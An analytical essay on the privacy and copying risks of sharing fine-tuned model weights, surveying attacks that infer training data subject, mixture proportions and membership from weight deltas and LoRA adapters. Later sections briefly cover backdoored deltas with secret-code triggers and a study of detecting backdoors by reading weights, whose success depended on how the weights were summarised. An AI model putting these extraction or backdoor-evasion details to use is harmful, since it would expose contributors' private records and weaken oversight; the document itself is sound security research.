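# Sharing and Subtracting Fine-Tuned Model Weights: Data Leakage, Copying and the Protection of Contributors

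## What contributors share and what subtraction can do

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the stored numbers it multiplies by. A large language model has billions of them. A developer first sets the weights through pretraining, which is costly and uses a very large, general collection of text or images. The result is a base model, which many developers publish. Other organisations then fine-tune the base model by continuing the training on a much smaller collection of their own, such as one hospital's scans or one firm's support tickets, until the model does their job better.

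Organisations can combine what models have learned from their data without combining the data itself. A hospital that may not release its scans can still send a partner the weights it fine-tuned on them. *LoRAccord* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining such models, says that "sharing model weights is much easier than sharing data". The hospital is a contributor, and the party that combines several contributions into one model is an aggregator. How much the hospital has given away depends on what others can work out from the weights, usually starting by subtracting one set of weights from another.

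### The delta

Write $\theta_{pre}$ for the full list of base weights and $\theta_{ft}$ for the same list after fine-tuning. The delta, which much of the literature calls a task vector, is the difference entry by entry:

$$\tau = \theta_{ft} - \theta_{pre}$$

Anyone who has both the base weights and the fine-tuned weights can compute the delta exactly, without the training data or any further training. So a contributor who publishes a fine-tuned version of a public base has also published the delta, intentionally or not. But if the contributor releases only a quantised copy, which stores each weight at lower precision, the subtraction returns the delta plus some rounding error.

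Most of what a fine-tuned model can do comes from pretraining, while the delta holds only what the contributor's own training changed. This is why the delta matters separately from the full weights. The simplest case is a single step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the model's error on the contributor's data rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way, so the delta is $\tau = -\eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{pre})$. This is a rescaled gradient, computed from the contributor's records and the base model. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the equality becomes an approximation, which Crisostomi (2026) derives under standard assumptions in *Model Merging*. If the approximation roughly holds, deltas should carry traces of the data behind them.

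Many contributors never produce a full fine-tuned model at all. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the base and trains only a correction to selected weight matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns the correction is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength. The rank $r$ is small, often a single or double digit. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified base. The saving is large: a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while at $r = 4$ the two factors have about 98,000 between them. With that rank, and with only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file for a customised GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB.

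The pair of small matrices, $B$ and $A$, is a LoRA adapter, which is a compressed delta. Their product gives $\tau$ at the adapted matrices, and $\tau$ is zero everywhere else. Hu and colleagues point out that a deployer can add the product to $W_0$ for speed and later subtract it to get $W_0$ back. Anyone with the combined weights $W$ and the public base $W_0$ can also compute $\Delta W = W - W_0$. This does not recover the original $B$ and $A$, since many pairs have the same product, but any of those pairs works equally well as an adapter.

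*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) excludes adapters from the threat it studies, on the ground that they do not expose full task vectors and so do not suit classical merging. Adapters seem more exposed than this suggests. The product $BA$ is a difference in the base model's own weight space, and Li and colleagues run ordinary task arithmetic on LoRA adapters as one of their baselines.

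### Adding and subtracting deltas

Merging builds one model out of several without further training. Its simplest form, task arithmetic, adds scaled deltas to the base:

$$\theta_{merge} = \theta_{pre} + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i$$

The aggregator chooses the scale $\lambda$, usually by trying several values. A toy model with four weights and two contributors, A and B, is enough to show how the operations work.

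| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| A's fine-tuned model | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| B's fine-tuned model | 1.0 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| A's delta | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| B's delta | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Merge of both, λ = 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Base minus A's delta | 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose B receives the merge and wants to recover A's delta. B needs only the merge, the base, its own weights and $\lambda$. B first subtracts half of its own delta from the merged weights, which leaves (1.1, −0.5, 1.85, 0.3). Subtracting the base and dividing by 0.5 then gives (0.2, 0, −0.3, 0), which is exactly A's delta.

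The two contributors interfere at the third weight. A's training pushed it down and B's pushed it up, so the merged value matches neither. In real models, this interference reduces accuracy considerably. Li and colleagues merged eight adapters for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, each trained on a different classification task. On the smaller of two versions, task arithmetic kept on average 63.4% of the accuracy each adapter had on its own task, and their own, more elaborate merge kept 79.8%. The best scale also varies between models. A value of 0.2 worked best for two small vision-language models but lowered accuracy on CLIP by 26 points. A merged model therefore does not fully preserve the skills of its parts, even where the parts can still be recovered by arithmetic, as in the toy example.

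Adding deltas works only if the models share a base. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function a network computes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count $(n!)^m$ such equivalent arrangements for $m$ hidden layers of $n$ units each. Two networks trained from different random starts settle on unrelated arrangements, so averaging their weights entry by entry might blend a unit that responds to fur with one that responds to wheels. Fine-tuning from a common base mostly leaves each unit in the role pretraining gave it.

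Distance matters as well. For two models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Song and Zheng give the bound

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{avg}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) \le \frac{C}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and $C$ is a ceiling on how sharply it curves. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, which keeps the right-hand side small. Closeness alone doesn't explain why one delta leaves another's task mostly undisturbed, though. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, a study of vision-language models, attributes that to a property which arises in pretraining: different directions in weight space govern the model's behaviour on separate kinds of input.

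To weaken a behaviour by negation, a developer fine-tunes the base to be good at it, computes the delta $\tau$, and subtracts it from the base: $\theta_{neg} = \theta_{pre} - \lambda\tau$. The last row of the toy example does this to A's skill with $\lambda = 1$. The target is usually an unwanted behaviour; *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists toxicity, untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination. Researchers score negation by how far accuracy on the target task falls while the model keeps its other abilities. The test in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) requires the edited model to retain at least 95% of its performance on a control task.

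Negation and the recovery that B performed above are both subtractions, but recovering a delta from a sum is algebra and works exactly whenever the other terms are known. Negation pushes the weights past the base to make the model worse at something, and whether it does has to be tested. Low accuracy afterwards doesn't establish that the skill is completely gone.

### Three settings

On a public model hub, anyone can download what a contributor uploads. The largest hub is Hugging Face, which held 1.86 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped them as family trees rooted in base models. Its metadata often names the base that a downloader would have to subtract. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses 3.02 million recorded parent–child links from a July 2025 snapshot. But the metadata is often incomplete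 or wrong. According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an earlier analysis of 1.82 million models found at least one critical field missing or wrong in 96% of them, and another, of 159,000 models, found that only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. A contributor who leaves the training data off the model's page has still uploaded the delta. Chen and colleagues describe a free-rider who downloads such a model and merges it into their own, gaining the skill without paying for the training and disregarding the licence.

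A consortium is more closed. Its members know one another, agree on a base model and send their weights to an aggregator, which returns one merged model to all of them. In the design of Li and colleagues, each hospital sends its adapter and some statistics on how the frozen base processes a few dozen of its unlabelled inputs, but keeps its labels and training data. The hospitals trust the aggregator, which receives every adapter separately. The merge they get back is itself a LoRA adapter, built by placing the members' factors side by side. By the paper's formula, its $B$ half consists of each member's $B$ matrix, unchanged apart from a common scale, so every member receives the others' $B$ matrices. Only the $A$ halves go through a transformation that mixes in everyone's statistics. Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the aggregator only the sum of the members' weights, would hide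 the individual adapters from it but would not change what members can do with the result.

In a marketplace, buyers want to test goods before paying, but sellers who show them first risk giving them away. *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) identifies this as Arrow's information paradox. Alipour and Amiri (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging*, address it with merged models. Sellers fine-tune a common base, and the buyer receives merges of various groups of sellers' models, never one seller's model alone, and scores each merge on its own test tasks. A seller's worth is its Shapley value, the average gain in performance when that seller joins a group, taken over all the orders in which the sellers could join. In simulations with nine text datasets and a small language model, the values obtained by merging had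 a rank correlation of 0.86 with those obtained by retraining on every combination of datasets. The buyer therefore learns roughly what each seller is worth, but also receives many overlapping merges, since nine sellers can form 502 groups of two or more. Subtracting one merge from another (differencing) could isolate a single seller's model, a risk that Alipour and Amiri recognise and try to prevent.

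### What a contributor may want to protect, and from whom

A contributor may want to keep its individual training records confidential. A hospital's first concern is to prevent anyone from reconstructing a patient's report from the weights, or even establishing that a given patient's report was in the training set, which researchers call membership inference. A contributor may separately want to protect facts about the dataset as a whole. A firm might not mind if someone confirmed that one support ticket was in its training data, but mind very much if a competitor learned that a third of its tickets concern one faulty product.

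Contributors may also want to protect the learned skill, which took data, labour and computing time to produce and which someone else can copy by adding a delta. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that starting from a fine-tuned model with a similar writing style can cut the cost of training a new one by up to 83%, which gives some idea of what a copy might be worth. Contributors may also want credit or payment. They may not receive it even when nothing leaks, because a merge does not show whose weights went into it or because dishonest sellers crowd out honest ones. In *LLM eBay*, the platform tests each model on hidden prompts and adjusts the seller's pay by how well the model's description matches the results. In a simulated market where 40% of sellers misreported, the average error in sellers' claims fell from 0.424 to 0.015.

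In practice, a contributor may want to protect some of these four assets and not others. Someone who uploads a model to a public hub has usually decided to give the skill away, but may still expect credit and is unlikely to have meant to release the training records. A seller who trained on public data may need to protect only the skill and the payment for it. A measure that secures one asset may not protect the other three, so a protection can be judged only for a particular asset and against a particular adversary.

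As is usual in security research, "adversary" here means any party that might take more than the contributor meant to give, whether or not it intends harm. The depth of its access matters most. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways models can work together by the access they need, from shallowest to deepest: sending requests to an interface, exchanging text, exchanging the scores a model gives each possible next word, and handling the weights. An ordinary user of a hosted model has the shallower kinds of access, while the operator of the machine that runs it can reach the weights unless something prevents this. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a typical case. A cloud company hosts a public base model, a specialist firm supplies a private adapter, and a client supplies confidential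 prompts, but neither the firm nor the client trusts the host.

The table below has no separate row for the marketplace buyer. Before paying, the buyer holds merges much like a consortium member, but usually has several that overlap. If the purchase includes the weights, the buyer becomes a downloader. The entries assume that nobody has added protection.

| Adversary | What it sees | Can it compute one contributor's delta? | Assets within reach |
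|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader | The released model or adapter, the public base, and whatever the model's page discloses | Yes, by one subtraction, or by multiplying out the adapter | Skill; possibly records and dataset facts; credit, if it republishes without naming the source |
| Aggregator | Every member's weights separately, plus any statistics they send | Yes, for every member | The same, for all members at once |
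| Fellow contributor | The merged model, the base and its own delta | Yes in a plain merge of two, if it knows λ; with more members, only the sum of the others' deltas, unless the merge keeps their factors apart | The merged skill; possibly records and dataset facts, with less certainty about whose they are |
| Cloud operator | Everything in the machine's memory: base, adapter, prompts and outputs | Yes | Skill; possibly records and dataset facts; also the clients' prompts |
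| User with query access | Answers to its own prompts, sometimes with next-word scores | Not by subtraction, since it holds no weights | Use of the skill, and whatever the answers disclose about records or the dataset |

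## Inferring the subject and make-up of the training data from a delta

A delta contains none of the contributor's records as such, but every record helped to shape it. Training reduces the average error over the contributor's $n$ examples, so for a single step of gradient descent the delta splits into one part per example:

$$\tau = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(-\frac{\eta}{n}\,\nabla \ell(x_i;\theta_{pre})\right)$$

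Here $\ell(x_i;\theta)$ is the error on example $x_i$ of a model with weights $\theta$, and each term is the change that one example made to the weights. An outsider can't recover the terms from their total, because many different sets of examples add up to nearly the same total. But the outsider can compute the change that some other text would have made to the base model's weights and check whether it points in the same direction as the delta. Text that resembles the contributor's data should usually pass this test.

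In practice, fine-tuning makes several passes over the data, and the later gradients are computed at weights that earlier updates have already changed. An outsider doesn't have those intermediate weights. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on seven image benchmarks in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. The first pass contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five passes all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the first (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). So gradients computed at the base model are a reasonable guide to the whole of fine-tuning. However, the analysis assumes plain gradient descent, while language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight.

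### Finding text that does the same job

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, built a search on this test. Their method, SELECT, takes the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and a large public collection of text, and looks for a small subset that would move the base model along the delta. It has five steps:

1. The fine-tuned model labels every public text. A classifier of news topics, for instance, assigns one of its four topics to each Wikipedia passage, however poor the fit.
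2. The attacker makes stand-ins for the missing intermediate weights by interpolating in a straight line between the base and the fine-tuned model.
3. At each of these points the attacker computes the gradient of every labelled text, using only the network's last layer to save time and memory.
4. A random projection shortens each gradient to 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving dot products, which are all that the comparison needs.
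5. Starting from an empty set, the attacker repeatedly adds the text that brings the summed push closest to the direction of the delta.

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so a text is useful if

$$-\nabla \ell(x;\theta_{pre})\cdot(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{pre})$$

is large. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the minus sign. Taken literally, it would favour texts that push the base model away from the fine-tuned one.

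The greedy selection in step 5 prevents redundancy. In the toy model of the previous section, contributor A's delta was (0.2, 0, −0.3, 0). Suppose three public texts would push the weights by P = (0, 0, −0.5, 0), Q = (0, 0, −0.4, 0) and R = (0.3, 0, 0, 0). P and Q have the highest dot products with the delta, 0.15 and 0.12, against 0.06 for R. But P and Q both move only the third weight, so their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the delta, compared with more than 0.99 for the sum of P and R.

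Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 10,000 examples of each of three classification tasks. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. They also tested ordinary text prediction with two Llama 3.2 models, of 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

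| Task | Random text | Texts with the lowest perplexity | Best-aligned texts, scored singly | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 63.0% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 classes (accuracy) | 40.2% | 53.0% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB film reviews, 2 classes (accuracy) | 55.2% | 54.4% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.76 | 9.93 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
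| Llama-3.2-1B (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.63 | 20.97 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

On AG News, SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random text and the true data, but only a third on film reviews. Scoring texts one at a time did worse than choosing at random on all five tasks, which fits the redundancy argument. On the smaller Llama model, the gradients added almost nothing, since taking the lowest-perplexity texts did about as well. On a four-way task, guessing gives 25% accuracy, but training on random Wikipedia passages gave 65.6%, because the fine-tuned model had labelled them. A good part of the copied skill therefore came from the labels, which an attacker could get just by querying the model. The experiment also somewhat favoured the attacker, because Morris and colleagues chose the best retrained version using a validation set, which someone with only the two models wouldn't have.

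SELECT did not recover the original records. Morris and colleagues turned the selected texts and the true ones into vectors that represent their meaning, then computed how far one set would have to move to become the other. On Llama-3.2-3B, that distance was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random text. They attribute the lack of improvement to a public collection that already resembled the true data. I doubt that this explains the size of the distances, because the distance fell to 0.685 when they replaced selected texts with true ones in a separate check. On AG News, the lowest-perplexity texts were slightly closer to the true data than SELECT's choice was (1.06 against 1.07), yet they trained a classifier that was 17 points worse. Texts can evidently be useful for training without being close to the original records, and SELECT finds such texts.

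SELECT's results depend heavily on the public collection it draws from. Its substitutes for AG News trained a classifier to 74% or 79% accuracy when they came from web or Wikipedia passages, but only 36% when they came from short film reviews. Confidentiality is at greater risk when the collection contains some of the contributor's own data. Accuracy and distance both improved as the share of true records in the collection rose, so an attacker might identify the public documents a contributor used. A contributor who trained on private tickets doesn't face that risk, but a competitor could still assemble a partial replacement for the tickets.

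### Estimating the proportions of a mixture

A competitor may care less about finding similar tickets than about learning that a third of them concern one faulty product. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate such proportions with the same alignment test. The attacker needs both models and a small labelled sample from the source that supplied the training data, with every category represented. WARP interpolates 15 points $\tilde\theta_t$ between the base and the fine-tuned model, and at each of them scores every sample by

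$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-\nabla \ell(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{ft}-\tilde\theta_t)}{\lVert\theta_{ft}-\tilde\theta_t\rVert}$$

which is the length of the sample's push in the direction of the fine-tuned weights. Averaging the scores within each category gives a table with one row per category and one column per point. A category that made up much of the training data should have high scores.

An attacker can turn the table into proportions in two ways. The simpler is to average each row and rescale the averages so that they sum to one. The other is to train a small neural network on examples, which the attacker must create by fine-tuning many models on known mixtures. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, which each have a little over 100 million parameters. They used four text datasets and treated each class label as a category. For each dataset, they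 fine-tuned 40 models on 5,000 examples each, with the categories mixed in different proportions.

With the trained network, the average error in a category's share was 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2, compared with 15.4 from guessing equal shares. On BERT the simple readout had an error of 8.6 points, worse than the 6.3 from membership inference with hits counted per category, although Huang and colleagues write that the simple readout outperforms every baseline. On GPT-2 it did outperform membership inference, with an error of 12.7 points against 14.1. WARP did worst relative to the other methods on Yahoo, the dataset with the most categories (ten). On GPT-2 even the trained network had an error of 6.3 to 6.4 points there, barely better than the 6.9 from guessing equal shares and worse than the 5.9 from membership inference.

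So WARP can roughly estimate a training mixture when the attacker already knows the categories and has samples of each. It would not reveal an unexpected category. To detect the faulty product, the competitor would first have to suspect it and obtain tickets about it. On a GPT-2-sized model, an estimate of one third could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### Reading an adapter without running it

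SELECT and WARP run candidate texts through the model. Other methods look only at the numbers in a LoRA adapter. The stored factors $B$ and $A$ are a poor starting point, because many different pairs have the same product. The singular value decomposition avoids this problem by writing the product as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

In each pattern, $v_k$ is the input direction to which the adapter responds, $u_k$ is the direction in which it changes the output, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the response. This decomposition depends only on $\Delta W$, apart from the signs of the vectors and the choice of vectors when singular values are tied. An attacker who recovers $\Delta W$ by subtracting the base from a fine-tuned model therefore gets the same patterns as one who downloads the adapter.

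The singular values alone can reveal how much data the contributor used. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) showed this early on for adapters to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Adapters trained on fewer images had larger singular values, probably because they overfit faster. The attacker trains adapters on datasets of known size, finds the closest match for each layer of the target adapter, and takes the most common size across layers. For datasets of one to six images, the average error was 0.36 images. In the range from 1 to 1,000 images, the average error was 41.77 images and 92% of answers were exactly right, but there were only five possible sizes (1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000). The method also works best when the attacker's adapters follow the target's training recipe. Adding a mirror image of each training image, a common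 way to enlarge a small dataset, cut accuracy from 86% to 60% in the range up to 50 images.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses the directions as well. It turns each pattern into an input for a transformer, which is trained on many labelled adapters to predict what an unseen adapter's training data had in common. Once the transformer is trained, the attacker needs only the target adapter and doesn't have to run the base model. The score below is the chance that an adapter with a given attribute ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

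| Adapters | Base model | Attributes to predict | W2T | Best method on raw factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Facial features | 89.6% | 60.7% |
| Birds | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Traits of the species | 73.7% | 50.4% |
| Comments | Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions expressed | 61.3% | 51.8% |

The decomposition accounts for most of the gain, since an earlier method that handles the ambiguity of the factors differently almost matched W2T on faces. The result for the language model is much weaker. It's hard to tell from these experiments whether language adapters hold less readable information or emotions are just a difficult attribute. The weights of language adapters clearly carry other information. W2T used them to predict the accuracy of adapters for a school science test to within about 0.3 percentage points on average, which would let a prospective buyer or copier judge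 the quality of a skill before using it.

Even within one kind of data, some attributes are easier to infer than others. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that each reproduce one synthetic face. A simple linear rule separated the adapters by sex or glasses much better than by whether the face was oval. Even the strong results may be somewhat too high, because most faces have several adapters and the random split could put adapters for the same face in both the training and test sets.

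Both methods require knowing in advance what to look for. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement for image adapters. It is intended for moderation, since an uploader may hide that an adapter produces pictures of a real person. Its method, SCOPE, first searches for words whose internal representation lines up with the strongest input directions $v_k$, without generating any images. It then generates images for a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter, and keeps a prompt if it gives consistent pictures that the base model would not produce. On adapters for real people, invented people and anime characters, the average distance between these pictures and the true subject was 0.114, where 0 is a perfect match. This compares with 0.383 for the best rival that also started without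 a concept, and 0.183 for a method that received pictures of the subject. SCOPE assumes that one subject dominates the adapter, which is true of most adapters for a face or character but may not be true of one that a firm trained on several kinds of work.

### Getting a description in words

The subject of a language adapter can rarely be shown in a picture, so several groups have tried to describe the delta in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe its own changes using a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first make thousands of deltas for one base model, each with a known description. They then train a single adapter that, when added to any of these fine-tuned models, makes the model correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" An attacker can then add this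 adapter to a fine-tuned model whose training data is unknown and ask the same question.

In the main test, each delta made the model bring up a particular topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained on 4,660 such deltas and tested on 100 new ones, using several Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 and Gemma3-4B 4.82, while asking the fine-tuned models directly gave 1.21 and 1.12. A second test was closer to what a contributor might fear. Each delta came from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the task was to produce the headline, which was not in the stories. The scores were 4.22 and 4.56.

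The failures limit how far these scores apply to a real contributor. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored only 1.25 on the Qwen3-4B news deltas, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics. The attacker must therefore guess the kind of fine-tuning well enough to make thousands of similar examples. Performance also dropped on Qwen3-4B when the fine-tuning had changed all the weights, though it held up on Gemma3-4B. When Goel and colleagues trained the method to report the secret codes, it found none in 100 attempts on each of five models. They suggest that a model can more easily produce the behaviour it learned than identify the input that triggers it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains in a similar way on several categories of behaviour at once, which might help with the poor performance on other kinds of fine-tuning.

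Another approach is to give a general-purpose language model a written summary of the weight change. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests whether such a reader can spot a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. From a one-page summary, the main reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which changed only the attention layers. An important table in the summary covered other layers, so it was empty for these adapters. When the same reader saw a page comparing the models' outputs, it flagged 41 of the 48. A reader can therefore miss something in a delta because of how the delta was summarised.

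In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) infer the subject of the training data from differences in activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Their method needs neither a collection of labelled deltas nor a guess at the subject. They feed 10,000 ordinary web texts to both the base and the fine-tuned model, take the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), and average the difference at each position. They interpret the averaged difference both by converting it into the words most closely associated with it and by adding a scaled-up version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first approach produced words including "stocks" and "investments". Under the second,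 the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, and most of the others gave bad advice or hid a word in a guessing game. An agent based on GPT-5 saw the results from the activation differences, could send five prompts to each fine-tuned model and its original, and had to say what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. It got most of the details right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the other agent.

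One of the 33 models shows why the effect of training is not always a good guide to the training data. The model was trained on number sequences that another model had generated, and it picked up a preference for cats from them. The agent reported that the model had been fine-tuned on content about cats and pets, and received full marks for finding the preference. Someone using the same method to find out what data a contributor held would have got the wrong answer.

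### Narrow and broad training data

Nearly all of these successes involve training data with one subject. A simple model of the sum of pushes helps to explain this. Suppose each example's push consists of a part $s$ that all examples share, such as the subject, and a part $e_i$ that is its own. The total over $n$ examples is

$$n s + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the individual parts of the examples' contributions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the shared part has grown 10,000-fold and the sum of the individual parts about 100-fold. If those examples cover ten equally common subjects, each subject's shared part comes from only 1,000 examples, and a reader of the delta must separate ten overlapping directions. The same reasoning suggests why the subject is easier to infer than any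 single record. Recovering a record verbatim depends on its individual part, which is one term among thousands.

Minder and colleagues found more direct evidence. They suspected that a model trained on a single subject learns to represent that subject all the time, because doing so always helps during training. When they removed this constant component from the activations, the models predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models tested, Qwen3 and Llama, also predicted ordinary web text better, as expected if the component were a form of overfitting. They also tried mixing web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one web text for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer identify the purpose reliably. Mixing in web text is a simple precaution for a contributor, but it also made the smallest Llama model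 learn the intended facts less well. It protects against one way of reading the activations, and other methods might still reveal something about the data.

For large models trained on broad data, the evidence is limited and mostly negative. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects, and a partial trace in vision-language models adapted to a specialist domain. SELECT's largest test used a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas the largest open models have around a trillion parameters. WARP is designed for mixtures, but its mixtures had at most ten categories, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether it would work after the several training stages of a modern language model. Diff Interpretation Tuning has worked only on deltas much like those it was trained on. Nobody has yet shown that these methods can recover the make-up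 of a large, mixed training set, but I would not infer that broad deltas are safe to share, given how much the backdoor results changed with the summary.

Many contributors, however, fine-tune on narrow data. A hospital's chest scans or a firm's support tickets have an obvious common subject, and the dataset is often small. Merging adapters might make that subject harder to infer, but Han and colleagues explicitly exclude merged adapters from their study. The closest evidence is a test in which Minder and colleagues compared narrowly tuned models with the base model from before chat training. The difference then also included all the chat training, but the agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before.

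## Recovering individual training records

Individual records are harder to recover from a delta than the dataset's subject, but they can still leak. Someone with a copy of a patient's report can test whether the hospital trained on it, and someone without a copy can try to get the fine-tuned model to reproduce the report. Access to the base model helps with both attacks, and an attacker who supplied the base model can do considerably more.

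### Testing a record the attacker already holds

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses, so the simplest form of membership inference flags every record on which the fine-tuned model has a low loss. This produces many errors, because the loss is also low on any text that is easy to predict. The base model offers a correction. It has normally never seen the contributor's private records, so its loss shows how hard a text was before fine-tuning, and the attacker can look at the drop:

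$$d(x) = \ell(x;\theta_{pre}) - \ell(x;\theta_{ft})$$

Fine-tuning on support tickets lowers the loss on support tickets in general, so a positive drop means little by itself. The attacker needs a drop well beyond that of similar tickets that the firm didn't use. The losses in this example are invented:

| Ticket | In the training set? | Loss, base model | Loss, fine-tuned model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
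| Password reset, standard wording | No | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Delivery delay, standard wording | Yes | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Rare pump fault, with part numbers | Yes | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Another rare fault | No | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

An attacker who flags every ticket with a fine-tuned loss below 1.0 picks the two with standard wording, one of which was not in the training data, and misses the pump fault. An attacker who instead flags every ticket whose loss fell by more than 1.0 after fine-tuning picks only the pump fault, which was in the training data. This attacker still misses the delivery ticket, because the base model could already predict most of it and fine-tuning lowered its loss only a little. Unusual records are therefore likely to be the most exposed.

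In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much the base model helps an attacker identify training records. The attacker downloads a LoRA adapter and the base model named on its page, as anyone can on a public hub, but doesn't know the training settings or even the subject of the data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B on news articles (AG News), chatbot conversations (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA), using 8,000 to 10,000 examples and three passes over the data. Each test mixed 512 training records with 512 records not used in training. The score is the AUC, the chance that a random training record ranks above a random record from the other group, so guessing gives 50%.

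| Data, on Llama-2 7B | Loss alone | Loss compared with base | Min-K%++ alone | Min-K%++ compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 64.8% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| OAsst | 53.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| MedQA | 60.0% | 60.9% | 68.9% | 77.5% |

Min-K%++ is a more refined test than the plain loss. It uses only the words the model predicted worst, and compares the probability of each with those of the alternatives at the same position. With the base model as a reference, it gave the best result on all three datasets. Ran and colleagues also tried other references, such as a second model that the attacker fine-tunes on similar news articles. These generally helped less than the base model, which the attacker can obtain for free.

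How long the contributor trains matters more than the choice of test. After ten passes the best AUC was close to 100%, especially on Llama-2, although by then the models had become worse at predicting new text. A contributor who stops when the model performs best avoids an AUC this high, but a model trained for only three passes still reached 77.5% on the medical questions. Larger models also seem more exposed. On AG News the best AUC was 60.3% for GPT-2 XL, 72.1% for Pythia and 76.5% for Llama-2, though three models from different families are weak evidence of a trend.

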